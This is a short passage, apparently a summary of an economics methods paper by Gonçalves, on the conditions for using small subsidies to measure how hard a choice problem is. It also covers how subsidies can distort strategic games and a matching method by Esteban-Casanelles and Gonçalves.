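The comparison also requires both problems to have the same stakes, because 5 cents matters less when the prize is larger. Tastes and ability must have the same distributions among the people facing each problem. Ability matters because the 2026 version shows that less able people respond more to a subsidy. Random assignment would balance ability, but tastes may still affect choices more in one problem than in the other. Some people must still choose each option after the subsidy. Gonçalves leaves open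 whether the method works when people don't recognize how hard a problem is.

In a game, a subsidy can change the problem it is supposed to measure. If player 2 knows that player 1 earns extra for choosing U, she will expect U more often, and player 1 may anticipate her reaction. An experimenter could avoid this by using Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's matching method, which would pair the subsidized player with an opponent whose own pay depends on someone without a subsidy.
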